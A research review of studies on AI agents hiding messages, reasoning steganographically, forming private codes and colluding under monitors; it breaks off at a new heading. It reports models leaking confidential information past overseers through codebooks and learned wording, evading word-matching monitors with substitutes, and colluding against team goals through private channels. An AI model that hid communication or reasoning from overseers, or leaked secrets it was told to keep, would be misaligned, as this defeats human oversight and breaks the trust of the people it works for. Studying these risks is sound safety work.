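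Random errors affected the two games differently. When the environment replaced 5 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, the Cartpole agent balanced the pole perfectly, but the image it sent had a few barely visible mistakes. The Pong agent sent its image perfectly but won only about 80 percent of its games. When half the actions were random, both the tasks and the messages failed. An overseer who used noise to disrupt such messages could therefore damage the task first, as in Moskowitz and Kang's database.

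Sokota and colleagues suggest that an agent could use this method to communicate under hostile observation and plausibly deny doing so. They leave that for future work, and their experiments measured how well the receiver could read the messages but didn't test whether a monitor could detect them. The guarantee holds only on average over messages, so an agent that kept sending the same message might show a pattern. The sender and receiver also need to share the method and a precise description of the agent's ordinary behavior. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) extends the approach to cases where the acting agent can receive only a limited amount of information about the message at each step.

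Developers have since applied the same principle to language-model agents for a benign purpose, marking an agent's behavior so that its owner can identify it later. According to *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a 2025 method called Agent-Guide makes some of an agent's plans more likely than others and looks for the resulting bias over many rounds. This method can show only whether the mark is present. *AgentMark* (2026) instead hides an identifier of several bits in the choice of plans without changing the probability of each plan. But those probabilities are the agent's own estimates of what it would do. If they are wrong, the marked agent will behave differently from an unmarked one, and a monitor with enough examples of both could find the difference.

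## Can language models hide messages when they are told or trained to?

Sokota and colleagues gave their agents a method for hiding messages and gave the receiver an exact description of the sender's ordinary behavior. A language model usually has neither, but it can phrase almost anything in many ways, and its choice of phrasing could carry a hidden message.

Researchers have tested whether models can use this freedom under three conditions. Some studies tell a model to hide a message and give it a scheme. Others give the same instruction but leave the model to devise the scheme. A few never mention hiding and only reward the model for a result that hiding would help it achieve. The first two kinds of study measure what a model can do, and the third can show whether hiding arises as a side effect of training.

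A message that gets through is not necessarily hidden, because it may be in an open code, as the auction bidders' messages were.

### Why agents might collude in secret

This research on AI agents began with *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024). In its setup, agents exchange messages through something like a shared log. A monitor reads every message and can decrypt any encrypted ones. A more powerful monitor can also inspect the agents' internal states, and an active one can insert messages. The agents secretly collude when they coordinate against the system designer's rules through messages that look innocent.

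Their argument for why agents would do this does not assume that the agents intend to deceive. Suppose an agent's reward is *g* + *h*, where *g* measures success at its main goal, such as increasing the value of a portfolio, and *h* measures whether it respects conditions, such as not committing fraud. If collusion raises *g*, and *h* falls only when the monitor notices, secret collusion earns more than either honest work or open collusion. For example, suppose *g* is 10 for honest work and 14 for collusion, and *h* is −6 if the monitor notices collusion and 0 otherwise. Honest work then earns 10, open collusion 8 and secret collusion 14.

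This assumes that hiding messages always works and never interferes with the agents' work. If it made them perform badly enough to lose 5 of those 14 points, honest work would be the better choice again. The incentive therefore depends on how well models can hide messages and how much the effort interferes with their work.

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills needed to hide messages. GPT-4 could encode and decode text in a standard format 92 percent of the time, but managed a simple letter-shifting cipher only 54 percent of the time. Two copies of GPT-4 that could not consult each other chose the same simple coding scheme in about 56 percent of attempts and the same complex one in about 16 percent. When a sender had to get a message past an overseer to a receiver, GPT-4 succeeded about 26 percent of the time.

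Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not do advanced steganography, and that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk. But larger models generally did better, and GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors.

In a separate case study, researchers gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, instructed it not to share the information, and told it that an overseer was reading its answers. GPT-4 refused to give a user advice based on the information until the researchers supplied background knowledge that it shared with the user and that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then used this knowledge as a codebook to pass the information on.

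### Hiding a short phrase on request

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) introduced a test that later researchers have reused. A model hides a phrase of one to four words, at most 20 characters long, in its answer to an ordinary request. Another copy of the model tries to recover the phrase, and a monitor judges whether the answer looks suspicious. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that the test showed leading models of the time could pass hidden messages.

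The phrases came from a list of 412. Identifying one of them would take at most 8.7 bits if the receiving model had the list, but it did not, so the sender had to convey the words themselves.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) repeated the message-passing test on newer models, with the same phrases and nearly the same instructions. They tested each model on six schemes and collected 400 answers per scheme, for a total of 7,200. For current models, these recovery rates replace the 2025 scores.

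| Model | Phrases recovered | Worst scheme | Best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 83% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 9% | 83% |

The rates are much higher than GPT-4's 26 percent in 2024, but Motwani and colleagues counted a message only if it got past an overseer, while Tailor and colleagues counted any phrase that the receiver recovered.

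Many of the recovered phrases were not well hidden. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini did best when they encoded the phrase as a string of characters in a standard format, and they usually put that string in the answer unchanged. All three models could decode nearly every such string, so a monitor that recognized the format could have done so too.

Other messages escaped notice. In a separate evaluation of six models and eight schemes, each model acted as a monitor and rated answers for suspiciousness from 0 to 10. Tailor and colleagues measured how often an answer with a hidden message got a higher rating than an ordinary answer, counting ties as half. A monitor that guessed would score 0.5. In 8 of the 48 combinations of model and scheme, the score was below 0.5, so the monitor tended to rate the ordinary answers as more suspicious. With one of these schemes, Gemini 3.5 Flash hid four bits in its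 choice of words and recovered them from all 400 answers. These answers were rated 0.47 on average, compared with 2.47 for ordinary ones.

Gemini hid its four bits from that monitor, but a different monitor might have detected them. The lowest score was 0.22, for GPT-5.4-mini, and a monitor that reversed the ranking, treating the least suspicious answers as the most suspicious, would have scored 0.78. The ordinary answers also did not come from exactly the same requests, so part of the difference may be unrelated to hidden messages.

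The smallest models mostly failed to hide messages. Llama 3.1 8B recovered 9 percent of its messages, and in about three-quarters of those cases the message appeared openly in the text.

Gemini often carried out a scheme in its own way. Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the phrase from patterns that the instructions had not specified in 675 of Gemini's 2,400 answers in the main test, compared with 23 answers from Claude and 8 from GPT-5.4-mini. They gave all three models 158 texts with one such pattern, nearly all of them written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude 1, although all three had the instructions for the scheme.

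A message can be hard to decode and still easy to notice. The other models could hardly decode some of Gemini's texts, but a monitor rated these texts as more suspicious than ordinary answers to the same requests in about 98 percent of comparisons. For another pattern that Gemini used with the same scheme, the figure was 72 percent.

Recovery rates may also include some guesswork. When the researchers changed one letter of a hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in 4, perhaps because it was correcting the spelling. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was not simply guessing.

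### Devising a scheme

Schulz and colleagues also asked models to design their own schemes for hiding a series of numbers in an answer. A fresh copy of the model then received the answer and a description of the scheme. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model, on this task with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behavior. The model quickly learned to pass the numbers.

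Inventing a usable scheme was therefore not a serious obstacle, but the receiver had a written description of the scheme. Agents without a description have to agree on a scheme some other way. The two copies of GPT-4 tried to do this by making the same choice, and Dineen and colleagues' agents did it through repeated interaction.

Models that can run code may also be capable of advanced steganography. Even GPT-4 could encrypt text with a code tool but not without one. Tailor and colleagues cite Rippin and colleagues (2026), who found that access to tools helps agents use sophisticated methods to hide messages.

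### Hiding that nobody asked for

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew and colleagues (2025) used optimization pressure to produce hidden messages. In their task, one model writes a summary and another makes a judgment based on it. A monitor watches the models as they learn, so they gain if useful information reaches the second model without the monitor noticing. Hidden messages emerged both when reinforcement learning changed a model's parameters and when the models only received feedback in their prompts.

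Models can learn to do this without anyone designing a code. Suppose the second model would judge better if it knew a fact that the summary is not allowed to state. The first model's wording varies between attempts, and some wordings happen to occur more often when the fact is true. If the second model responds to these wordings, the reward rises, and training reinforces both the wording and the response. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that reinforcement learning can simultaneously teach a model to produce a signal and to respond to it.

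Schulz and colleagues count the result from Mathew and colleagues as steganography because the models concealed information inside other text. Anwar and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that some hidden messages survive paraphrasing.

A model can also convey information that a rule forbids it to state, in a way that a careful reader could notice. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide each case from its summary alone. In the training data, the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. The researchers penalized explicit mentions of nationality but trained the model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones.

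The model got about 90 percent of the decisions right, compared with 70 percent for a rule based on income and expenses. The original model did as well as the trained one when it read the same summaries. The summaries didn't name nationalities, which was banned, but any capable reader could detect the tone.

### Penalizing words in a model's reasoning

Skaf and colleagues studied the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers may be tempted to train objectionable statements out of this text because customers see it or because they hope to prevent the behavior it describes. The researchers rewarded correct answers and penalized certain words, which a monitor searched for only by exact match. They did not tell the models to hide anything.

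In a multiplication task, a small model replaced forbidden terms with others that meant the same thing. It kept finding new ones even after the list of forbidden terms had grown to about 70 entries. In another task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up after a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails." It learned to use arbitrary letters instead.

Only one of three training runs on the coin task produced such a code within six hours. The researchers also helped the code emerge by letting the model learn the task before they introduced the penalties in stages. They penalized very short reasoning too, so that the model could not avoid the forbidden words by writing almost nothing.

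The model used the substitute letters to calculate its answers. It normally answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. When the researchers filled in the same letter for the first flip in every question, accuracy fell to about 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Accuracy stayed at 98 percent when they filled in only the label for the first flip and let the model supply the letter.

In a third task, a larger model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and was penalized for writing the characters' names. It learned to refer to them in other ways, such as by nickname, and answered about as well as before. It did the same with names that weren't in its training, so it had learned a general habit, not just a list of replacements.

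The models in these experiments used unusual codes but did not hide their reasoning from an attentive reader. Although their substitutes got past a monitor that matched exact words, someone reading the coin-flip reasoning could probably work out what the letters meant. Schulz and colleagues also describe the reasoning as legible.

Anwar and colleagues measured this difference in a similar experiment. Let *I*ᵣ be the improvement in the intended reader's accuracy from seeing a text, and *I*ₒ the improvement in an outsider's. Their measure is

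1 − *I*ₒ/*I*ᵣ.

The measure is 0 if the outsider benefits as much as the intended reader, and 1 if the outsider does not benefit at all. The researchers trained models to use codewords in the coin task, then gave those models' reasoning to an outsider model that did not know the codewords and had to answer immediately. The measure was 0.70 for a code with two codewords and 0.92 for one with four. It fell for the two-codeword version when other outsiders were allowed to reason for longer, because they more often worked out what the codewords meant.

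### Can a model do its reasoning in secret?

A model might evade a monitor more completely by doing its real reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues call this steganographic reasoning. It is harder than hiding a message because the model has to read back each hidden result to calculate the next one.

They first tried prompting eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. They left out Anthropic's Claude models, which often refused. In one task, a model had to track a ball hidden under one of five cups through ten moves while writing about an unrelated topic.

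Several combinations of model and scheme hid numbers accurately without looking suspicious to a monitor when the prompt supplied the numbers, but almost none did when the models had to calculate the numbers themselves. In that case, the hidden values were right for the first few steps and then no better than chance. The models had probably worked out the first few internally and merely written them down.

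Training helped only partly. With reinforcement learning and a scheme supplied by the researchers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took about 100 training steps to learn to hide values it was given. When it had to calculate the values itself, it got only 69 percent right after 760 steps, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also trained six models on worked examples. The models learned steganographic reasoning in 6 of 11 combinations of model and task. In those cases, it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as hiding given values.

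Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the visible task involved many arbitrary choices. In one such task, the model tried random combinations of items to find a valuable set to pack. It could use its choice of combinations to record the hidden calculation without making its answer look worse. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do this from a prompt alone, and it kept an accurate hidden record for all 24 steps. It got the final result right 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it could not write anything down.

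Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned the packing version within about 20 training steps when the researchers rewarded each correctly hidden value. When they rewarded only the final result, it remained at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was always right by step 30. The prompt had described the scheme, but the larger model discovered that it was useful and started using the hidden record without being directly rewarded for doing so.

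To check whether the trained models relied on their hidden records, the researchers changed one recorded value and let the models continue. In the two packing runs with reinforcement learning, 84 and 71 percent of the later values were consistent with the changed value, so the models were mostly calculating from what they had written.

Schulz and colleagues also reexamined the main earlier sign of such reasoning. Zolkowski and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a tracking task when instructed to hide its reasoning. It got about 75.5 percent of answers right with each of two hiding schemes, compared with 72.1 percent without hiding. But the hiding instructions also explained the task more fully.

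GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues tested seven models of similar ability and gave the comparison group the same explanation. Only two models still benefited, and only from one scheme. In a larger test, they gained 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points, but the values in their text were no more accurate than chance. The 2025 gain was therefore probably not due to hidden reasoning.

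These failures may not last. Schulz and colleagues could afford to train only small and mid-sized models with reinforcement learning, and they tested the leading models only with prompts. In the packing task, only the more capable models succeeded, whether they were prompted or trained with rewards for the final result alone. Agents also make many arbitrary choices in their ordinary work, such as variable names in a program, and these could carry hidden reasoning in the same way.

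## Can agents develop a private code that nobody gave them?

In most of the experiments described so far, models had help hiding a message: a scheme in the prompt, a written description for the receiver, or training that rewarded the result. Dineen and colleagues instead paired models that had never interacted, gave them no code or example of one, and kept their parameters fixed. The agents could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

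The receiver guesses one of four private values from the sender's message about a public report, and both agents then learn only whether the guess was right, which is one bit of feedback per round. The receiver never sees the true value, even after a mistake, and in the simplest version the sender never sees the guess.

### Learning a code from yes and no

One bit per round is enough to learn a code if the sender always uses the same sentence for the same value. Suppose the receiver learns by elimination. The first time a sentence appears, the receiver has a one in four chance of guessing its value. It rules out that value if the guess is wrong and keeps it if the guess is right. On average, it guesses correctly half the time on the sentence's second appearance, three-quarters of the time on the third, and always from the fourth.

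Dineen and colleagues calculate that such a receiver would reach 71 percent accuracy after eight rounds and 99 percent after 24. A receiver that also used the fact that no two sentences share a value would reach 97 percent after eight. But no receiver can be sure of working out the whole code in fewer than five rounds, because distinguishing 24 possible codes takes about 4.6 bits.

Agreeing on a code is harder when both agents are learning, because after a failed round the sender may switch to a different sentence just as the receiver changes its interpretation of the old one.

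In the sentence-selection game, the sender chose among four summaries of an inspection report. The researchers shuffled the summaries every round so that their position could not serve as a code. They told the sender to keep the value confidential, and told both agents to maximize the team's score without explaining what earned points. No monitor checked the messages, since all four summaries were harmless.

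The researchers ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models. They then tested each pair on extra rounds that did not add to its memory. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, identified the value 95 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Six of the nine pairings did better than chance.

Success also depended on which model sent the messages and which received them. Sol could often read messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two switched roles, accuracy was no better than chance. As the receiver, Sonnet made the same guess in every final test.

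To measure the effect of feedback, the researchers took 20 games between Sol agents that had reached 54 percent accuracy after eight rounds and continued each game twice, once with feedback and once without. By round 24, accuracy was 88 percent with feedback and 58 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 to 42 percentage points.

A test with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver showed that the feedback had to be accurate. Pairs given true scores reached 53 percent, while pairs given scores drawn at random from earlier rounds stayed at 24 percent. The agents were therefore learning from which guesses had succeeded, not from practice alone.

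### Passing a secret through incident updates

In the network-security experiment, the sender wrote its own messages. It worked for a security company and knew which of four connections was malicious, but was instructed not to reveal it. The receiver worked for a customer, and the team earned a point if the receiver blocked the malicious connection.

The sender had to summarize a short public report in one sentence of 12 to 20 words. The report stated that logs were available for review, a team was handling the case, the investigation was continuing and updates would follow. The report was the same in every round, while the malicious connection changed at random.

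An automatic check rejected digits and any word on a list of suspicious words. A monitor then compared the sentence with the report and blocked unsupported claims, apparent disclosures and anything that looked like a code. Each of five models acted as sender in ten games of 60 rounds, and Sol was both receiver and monitor in every game.

The table gives the results of the final tests, 16 per game. The middle column counts rejected updates as failures. The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves them out.

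| Sender | Updates delivered | Correct, all updates | Correct, delivered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 38% |

Sol and Terra established a working code in all ten of their games. Opus did so in three, so its average doesn't represent its individual games well. In one of those three, it used a spelling pattern that the receiver could usually read even without remembering earlier rounds, which made it closer to an open code than a private one. Most of Luna's updates reached the receiver but contained no useful information.

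Sonnet's 3.8 percent is far below chance because 90 percent of its final updates were rejected. Only about 16 arrived, too few to show whether they carried any information. Sol could learn to read Sonnet's choices in the sentence-selection game, so the low score here is mainly due to those rejections.

Accuracy can be converted into bits. If the receiver is wrong with probability *e*, and its errors fall evenly on the three other connections, each update carries

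2 + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) + *e* log₂(*e*/3) bits.

For a receiver that guesses at random, *e* is 0.75 and the result is zero. With Sol's accuracy of 98.8 percent, *e* is 0.012 and the result is about 1.89 bits, close to the maximum of 2. If the errors were uneven, the figure would be slightly higher.

### How ordinary words acquired a private meaning

In the first game between Sol agents, the final updates for two of the connections began with the same words about logs being available for review. The sender then wrote that "the investigation team remains assigned" for one connection and that "the assigned team continues investigating" for the other. A customer would learn much the same from either sentence, but the receiver had learned that each referred to a different connection. It identified the right connection in all 16 final tests of that game.

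In theory, free wording makes a code harder to learn. Dineen and colleagues consider a sender that is equally likely to choose any of a trillion messages. A receiver that learned the meaning of each message separately would still be at 25 percent after 24 rounds, because it would almost never see the same message twice. The sender in the first game avoided this problem by settling on one sentence for each connection.

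Some updates did not fully match the report. For a third connection in the same game, the sender wrote that the logs were "under review," although the report said only that they were available for review. The monitor should have blocked this claim as unsupported but let it through.

The code worked without such additions. The researchers reviewed all 320 final updates from Sol and Terra and found 228 that neither added to the report nor spelled out a connection's name. The receiver identified the right connection from 220 of them, or 96 percent, but it needed its memory of earlier rounds. When the researchers substituted an update written for another connection, the receiver chose that connection instead.

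### Expectations shared before the first message

Two agents can also agree on a code without interacting if the same choice seems natural to both. Dineen and colleagues tested this by asking separate copies of Sol to match the numbers 1 to 4 with four sentences, which described clear skies, gathering clouds, steady rain and a severe thunderstorm. Copies acting as sender and copies acting as receiver chose the same order, from clear skies to the thunderstorm.

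In games where the sender followed this order, a new receiver understood every message before getting any feedback. When the researchers reassigned the sentences to conflict with the order, the receiver got every message wrong at first, but feedback corrected it by round eight. Unlike in the confidential games, the researchers told the agents that each sentence stood for one number and that their shared goal was a correct guess.

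Shared expectations helped less with other sentences. For the four compass points, separate copies agreed perfectly when asked, but receivers began play with only 59 percent accuracy. For the inspection summaries from the sentence-selection game, agreement was 65 percent, and receivers playing against the preferred code started at 25 percent. This suggests that the Sol pairs succeeded in that game mostly by learning.

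The agents may still have had a small head start. Without memory of earlier rounds, Sol chose the summary ending in "nothing outstanding" for the value 0 in 79 of 80 tests, perhaps because "nothing" suggests zero.

A list that seems random to a person can also suggest an order to a model. The researchers gave pairs of Sol agents 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters. The pairs matched sentences to numbers correctly 91 percent of the time before any feedback, compared with less than 2 percent for guessing. They may have used alphabetical order.

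But expectations can be hard to unlearn when there are many messages. In another test with 64 sentences, the sender shifted the natural order by half the list. Accuracy started at zero and was only 3 percent after 24 rounds, partly because the receiver had seen only 24 of the sentences in use.

Economists call a choice that stands out to everyone a focal point, after work by Thomas Schelling. In the German spectrum auction, an even split of ten blocks was an obvious choice for two bidders. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find focal points, using questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player picks an option from a list and earns points only if another player, whom it cannot contact, picks the same one.

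The researchers scored coordination by multiplying the chance that two random players match by the number of options, so random choices score about 1. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, Meta's Llama models 2.50 and Alibaba's Qwen models 2.14. When they combined answers from different model families, people did clearly better than the models. Agents built on the same model, or on closely related ones, therefore have an advantage in agreeing on a code.

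Models and people did not always find the same options salient. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match a partner mostly chose Florida. Models tended to choose whichever option came first, which did not help them match because the order varied. When the researchers encouraged the models to pick the option most unlike the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. More reasoning did not reliably help, and the models sometimes reasoned at length and still picked the first option.

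Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, found that shared expectations can extend even to codes that models make up. They asked a sender to invent a code that outsiders would not understand and use it to describe ten images. The receiver saw the same images and invented its own code without seeing the sender's, then had to work out which image the sender was describing.

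With photographs, two copies of the Pixtral model succeeded 71 percent of the time. A third copy that did not know about the code succeeded 12 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o, which had also invented its own code, identified only 14 percent of the images that Pixtral described.

GPT-4o's codes were less private. On pictures of flags, its receiver was right 71 percent of the time, but an uninformed copy was still right 53 percent of the time. These models had been told to be covert, so the experiment shows how compatible their invented codes were, but not whether they would have hidden anything unprompted.

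### Codes that agents develop openly

Language models can also develop codes when they have nothing to hide. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other knew which treatment each symptom required. Each character they sent took one second off the time they had to save the patient.

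With 2,000 seconds, GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in English and nearly always succeeded. With 150 seconds, they needed shorter messages. In one game, GPT 5.4 wrote "@L12gA" as an instruction to play a gentle tone near all six sides of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

The agents developed such codes only when the researchers let them discuss their performance between rounds with no character limit. They used these discussions to agree openly on abbreviations and rules. Without the discussions, the agents mostly failed under the tight limit, and even with them they failed in most cases. Two less capable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, did not develop codes under any condition.

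Dineen and colleagues' agents had no such opportunity to talk, so they solved a harder coordination problem, though they had only four meanings to convey. Their codes were also harder to notice than "@L12gA", which is visibly not English. A monitor with access to the earlier discussions could also look up what "@L12gA" means.

Newcomers could learn the codes without having seen those discussions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one of the two agents after 14 rounds and showed the newcomer up to ten rounds of earlier messages and actions. Teams did better on average when the newcomer had seen more rounds, but results varied widely between codes. Llama 3.3 70B could partly learn a code developed by Sonnet, although it could not invent one itself.

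The agents in *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) had more help than those in Dineen and colleagues' game. The researchers told two copies of GPT-5.4-mini to build a code for eight objects out of meaningless letters. In each round, the receiver chose among four of the objects, and both agents then learned which one was correct, so the receiver did not have to find the answer by elimination.

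After 150 rounds, the best well-tested setup reached 87 percent accuracy. Each agent had a private notebook, and there were 25 possible messages, about three times the number of objects. With exactly eight messages, average accuracy was 54 percent. If the sender used one message for two objects early on, at least one other message went unused. The agents rarely agreed on using it to fix the problem, and the confusion usually lasted for the rest of the game.

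A sender writing free-form text has almost unlimited spare messages. But the sentence-selection game had only four sentences for four values, and Sol pairs still did well, so a more capable model may be able to recover from early mistakes that a weaker one can't. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, and Talebirad and colleagues ran most of their settings only once. They also found that senders sometimes changed the meaning of messages that were already settled, which undid what the receiver had learned.

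Conventions can also spread through groups. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters and earned points if its partner had picked the same one. The agents remembered only their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a larger group, yet the whole population settled on one letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened within about 15 rounds.

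Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, that the models' training data may have included accounts of such experiments. They described the game to 14 models and found that most recognized that it was a coordination game and that repeating a successful choice was a good strategy. The models could therefore have been recalling a result from their training data rather than developing a new convention.

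Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that recognizing the game does not tell an agent which letter will win. The models also assumed they had only one partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters, and the group might never have agreed.

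Both points seem right, and they also apply to private codes. Sol has probably learned from its training data how signaling games work, which may help it look for a code. But it couldn't have learned from that data that a remark about a team remaining assigned would refer to a particular connection.

### How much did the setup help?

The incident task gave the agents a strong reason to pass on the secret. The team scored only when the receiver blocked the malicious connection, and the receiver had no other information about which one it was. If the sender had obeyed the confidentiality instruction, the team would have scored one point in four rounds on average. Many real agents can achieve their goals without disclosing a secret, and this experiment does not show what they would do.

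The same two agents also met 60 times, summarized the same report each time and had only four possibilities to distinguish. A receiver whose partners changed often would have less chance to learn any one sender's habits. It would also need more rounds to learn a code with more possibilities, unless the two agents already shared expectations about the code.

The sender had another advantage in this task because it could see which connection the receiver blocked. If the sender wrote an update for one connection and the receiver blocked another, the sender could save that wording to signal the second connection later. In the sentence-selection game, the sender learned only that the guess had been wrong.

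Two earlier studies of Sol pairs suggest that these details matter. In one, the researchers allowed the sender to signal through its wording and varied the public report independently of the secret. All seven pairs established a code within 40 rounds, and receivers correctly decoded 107 of the 112 final messages. In the other, the sender had to keep the value confidential, and only 2 of 20 games met the same standard after 60 rounds.

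The confidentiality instruction may explain part of this difference, but the two studies also differed in their reports, monitors and sender feedback. Sol then succeeded in all ten incident games despite a similar instruction. It can therefore form a private code under these conditions, but it is unclear which of those conditions it needs.

### Did the senders mean to leak?

A working code does not show that either agent intended to create one. Suppose a sender happens to use a certain sentence for value 2, the receiver happens to guess 2, and the team scores. If the sender tends to repeat sentences that scored for a value, and the receiver tends to repeat guesses that scored for a sentence, a code will develop even if neither thinks of the sentence as a message about the value.

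It is well known that agents can develop their own code in the signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis described. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) recounts how Brian Skyrms showed that codes can arise in this game without any planning, through replicator dynamics, in which more successful strategies become more common.

This explanation fits the sentence-selection game especially well because the researchers did not tell the agents what earned points. A sender could have noticed that some choices scored better without realizing that the receiver was guessing the confidential value.

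In the incident task, the sender knew that the team scored when the receiver blocked the malicious connection. It could easily have complied with the confidentiality instruction by sending the same sentence every time. Sol and Terra instead matched their wording to the secret almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence of a deliberate leak, but a model could still have repeated successful wordings without recognizing that it was disclosing anything.

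The failures are also hard to interpret. Luna's updates may have revealed nothing because it obeyed the instruction or because it could not establish a code. The monitor may have rejected Sonnet's updates because they hinted at the finding or because they contained unsupported claims.

Removing the reward would not settle the question either. Without scores, pairs with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver stayed at 25 percent in the sentence-selection game. That result would be expected whether they were signaling on purpose or just repeating what worked. A more informative test would keep the feedback but make the score depend on something other than the secret. If the sender's wording still came to reveal the secret, the agents would not be doing it for the score.

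## Do AI agents collude when they have the chance, and do they need hidden messages?

Some agents can hide messages, but this does not show that they would use them to collude. Researchers have studied what agents do when they are given a private channel, when someone offers them an unfair advantage, and when they can communicate only through prices. OpenAI has also documented an incident in which its agents set up their own channel.

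### A private channel in a cooperative team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied teams of language-model agents that share a goal, such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies through a hospital. The agents discuss their plans on a board that everyone can read, then act individually. The researchers wrote the formula for the team's score, so they can calculate the score for any combination of actions.

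They define collusion as coordination among some of the agents that steers the team away from its shared goal. Let *F* be the team's score, *x*\* the actions the team takes in normal operation, and *x*′ the actions it takes when a coalition of two or more agents deviates. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*′) ≥ Δ.

This formula alone cannot distinguish collusion from incompetence, because two agents that choose badly also lower the team's score. The researchers therefore measured who benefited. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have earned, given what everyone else did, minus the reward it earned. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of its members. If outsiders missed out on 3 points on average and members on 1, the advantage is 2. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

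The researchers then picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel as well as the public board. In one version, they described the channel neutrally and did not mention collusion. In another, they told the two agents to maximize their own combined reward. They tested 19 models and compared both versions with teams that had only the public board.

| Change compared with teams that had no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to favor the pair |
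|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The result of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence that a private channel leads to collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would go up about a third of the time. Across all 19 models, the average advantage rose by 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The collusion ratings did rise reliably, by an average of 0.51 points. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion mainly as something agents attempt in their messages.

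Some of those messages may have been harmless too. In one private message, an agent without collusive instructions told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they "avoid duplicates." The rating scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point is hard to interpret. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another place to talk.

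GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Its advantage had risen a lot in the main test, so the researchers expanded its evaluation from 10 random setups to 50. The private channel raised the model's advantage by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers call this result exploratory because they picked the model after seeing its earlier results.

Agents also planned to collude and then failed to do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper." Two Kimi K2 agents told to favor each other gained little, even when they acted first, and they passed up better actions that were available to them. Success also depended on an agent's role. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments, which had fewer useful actions.

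The colluding agents wrote to each other in plain language, so a monitor with access to the private channel could understand them. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, the researchers had another copy of the model read the channel and post a report on the public board if it found any coalition planning. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. The experiment did not test whether agents would start disguising their messages once they knew a monitor was reading them.

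### Do agents accept an unfair advantage?

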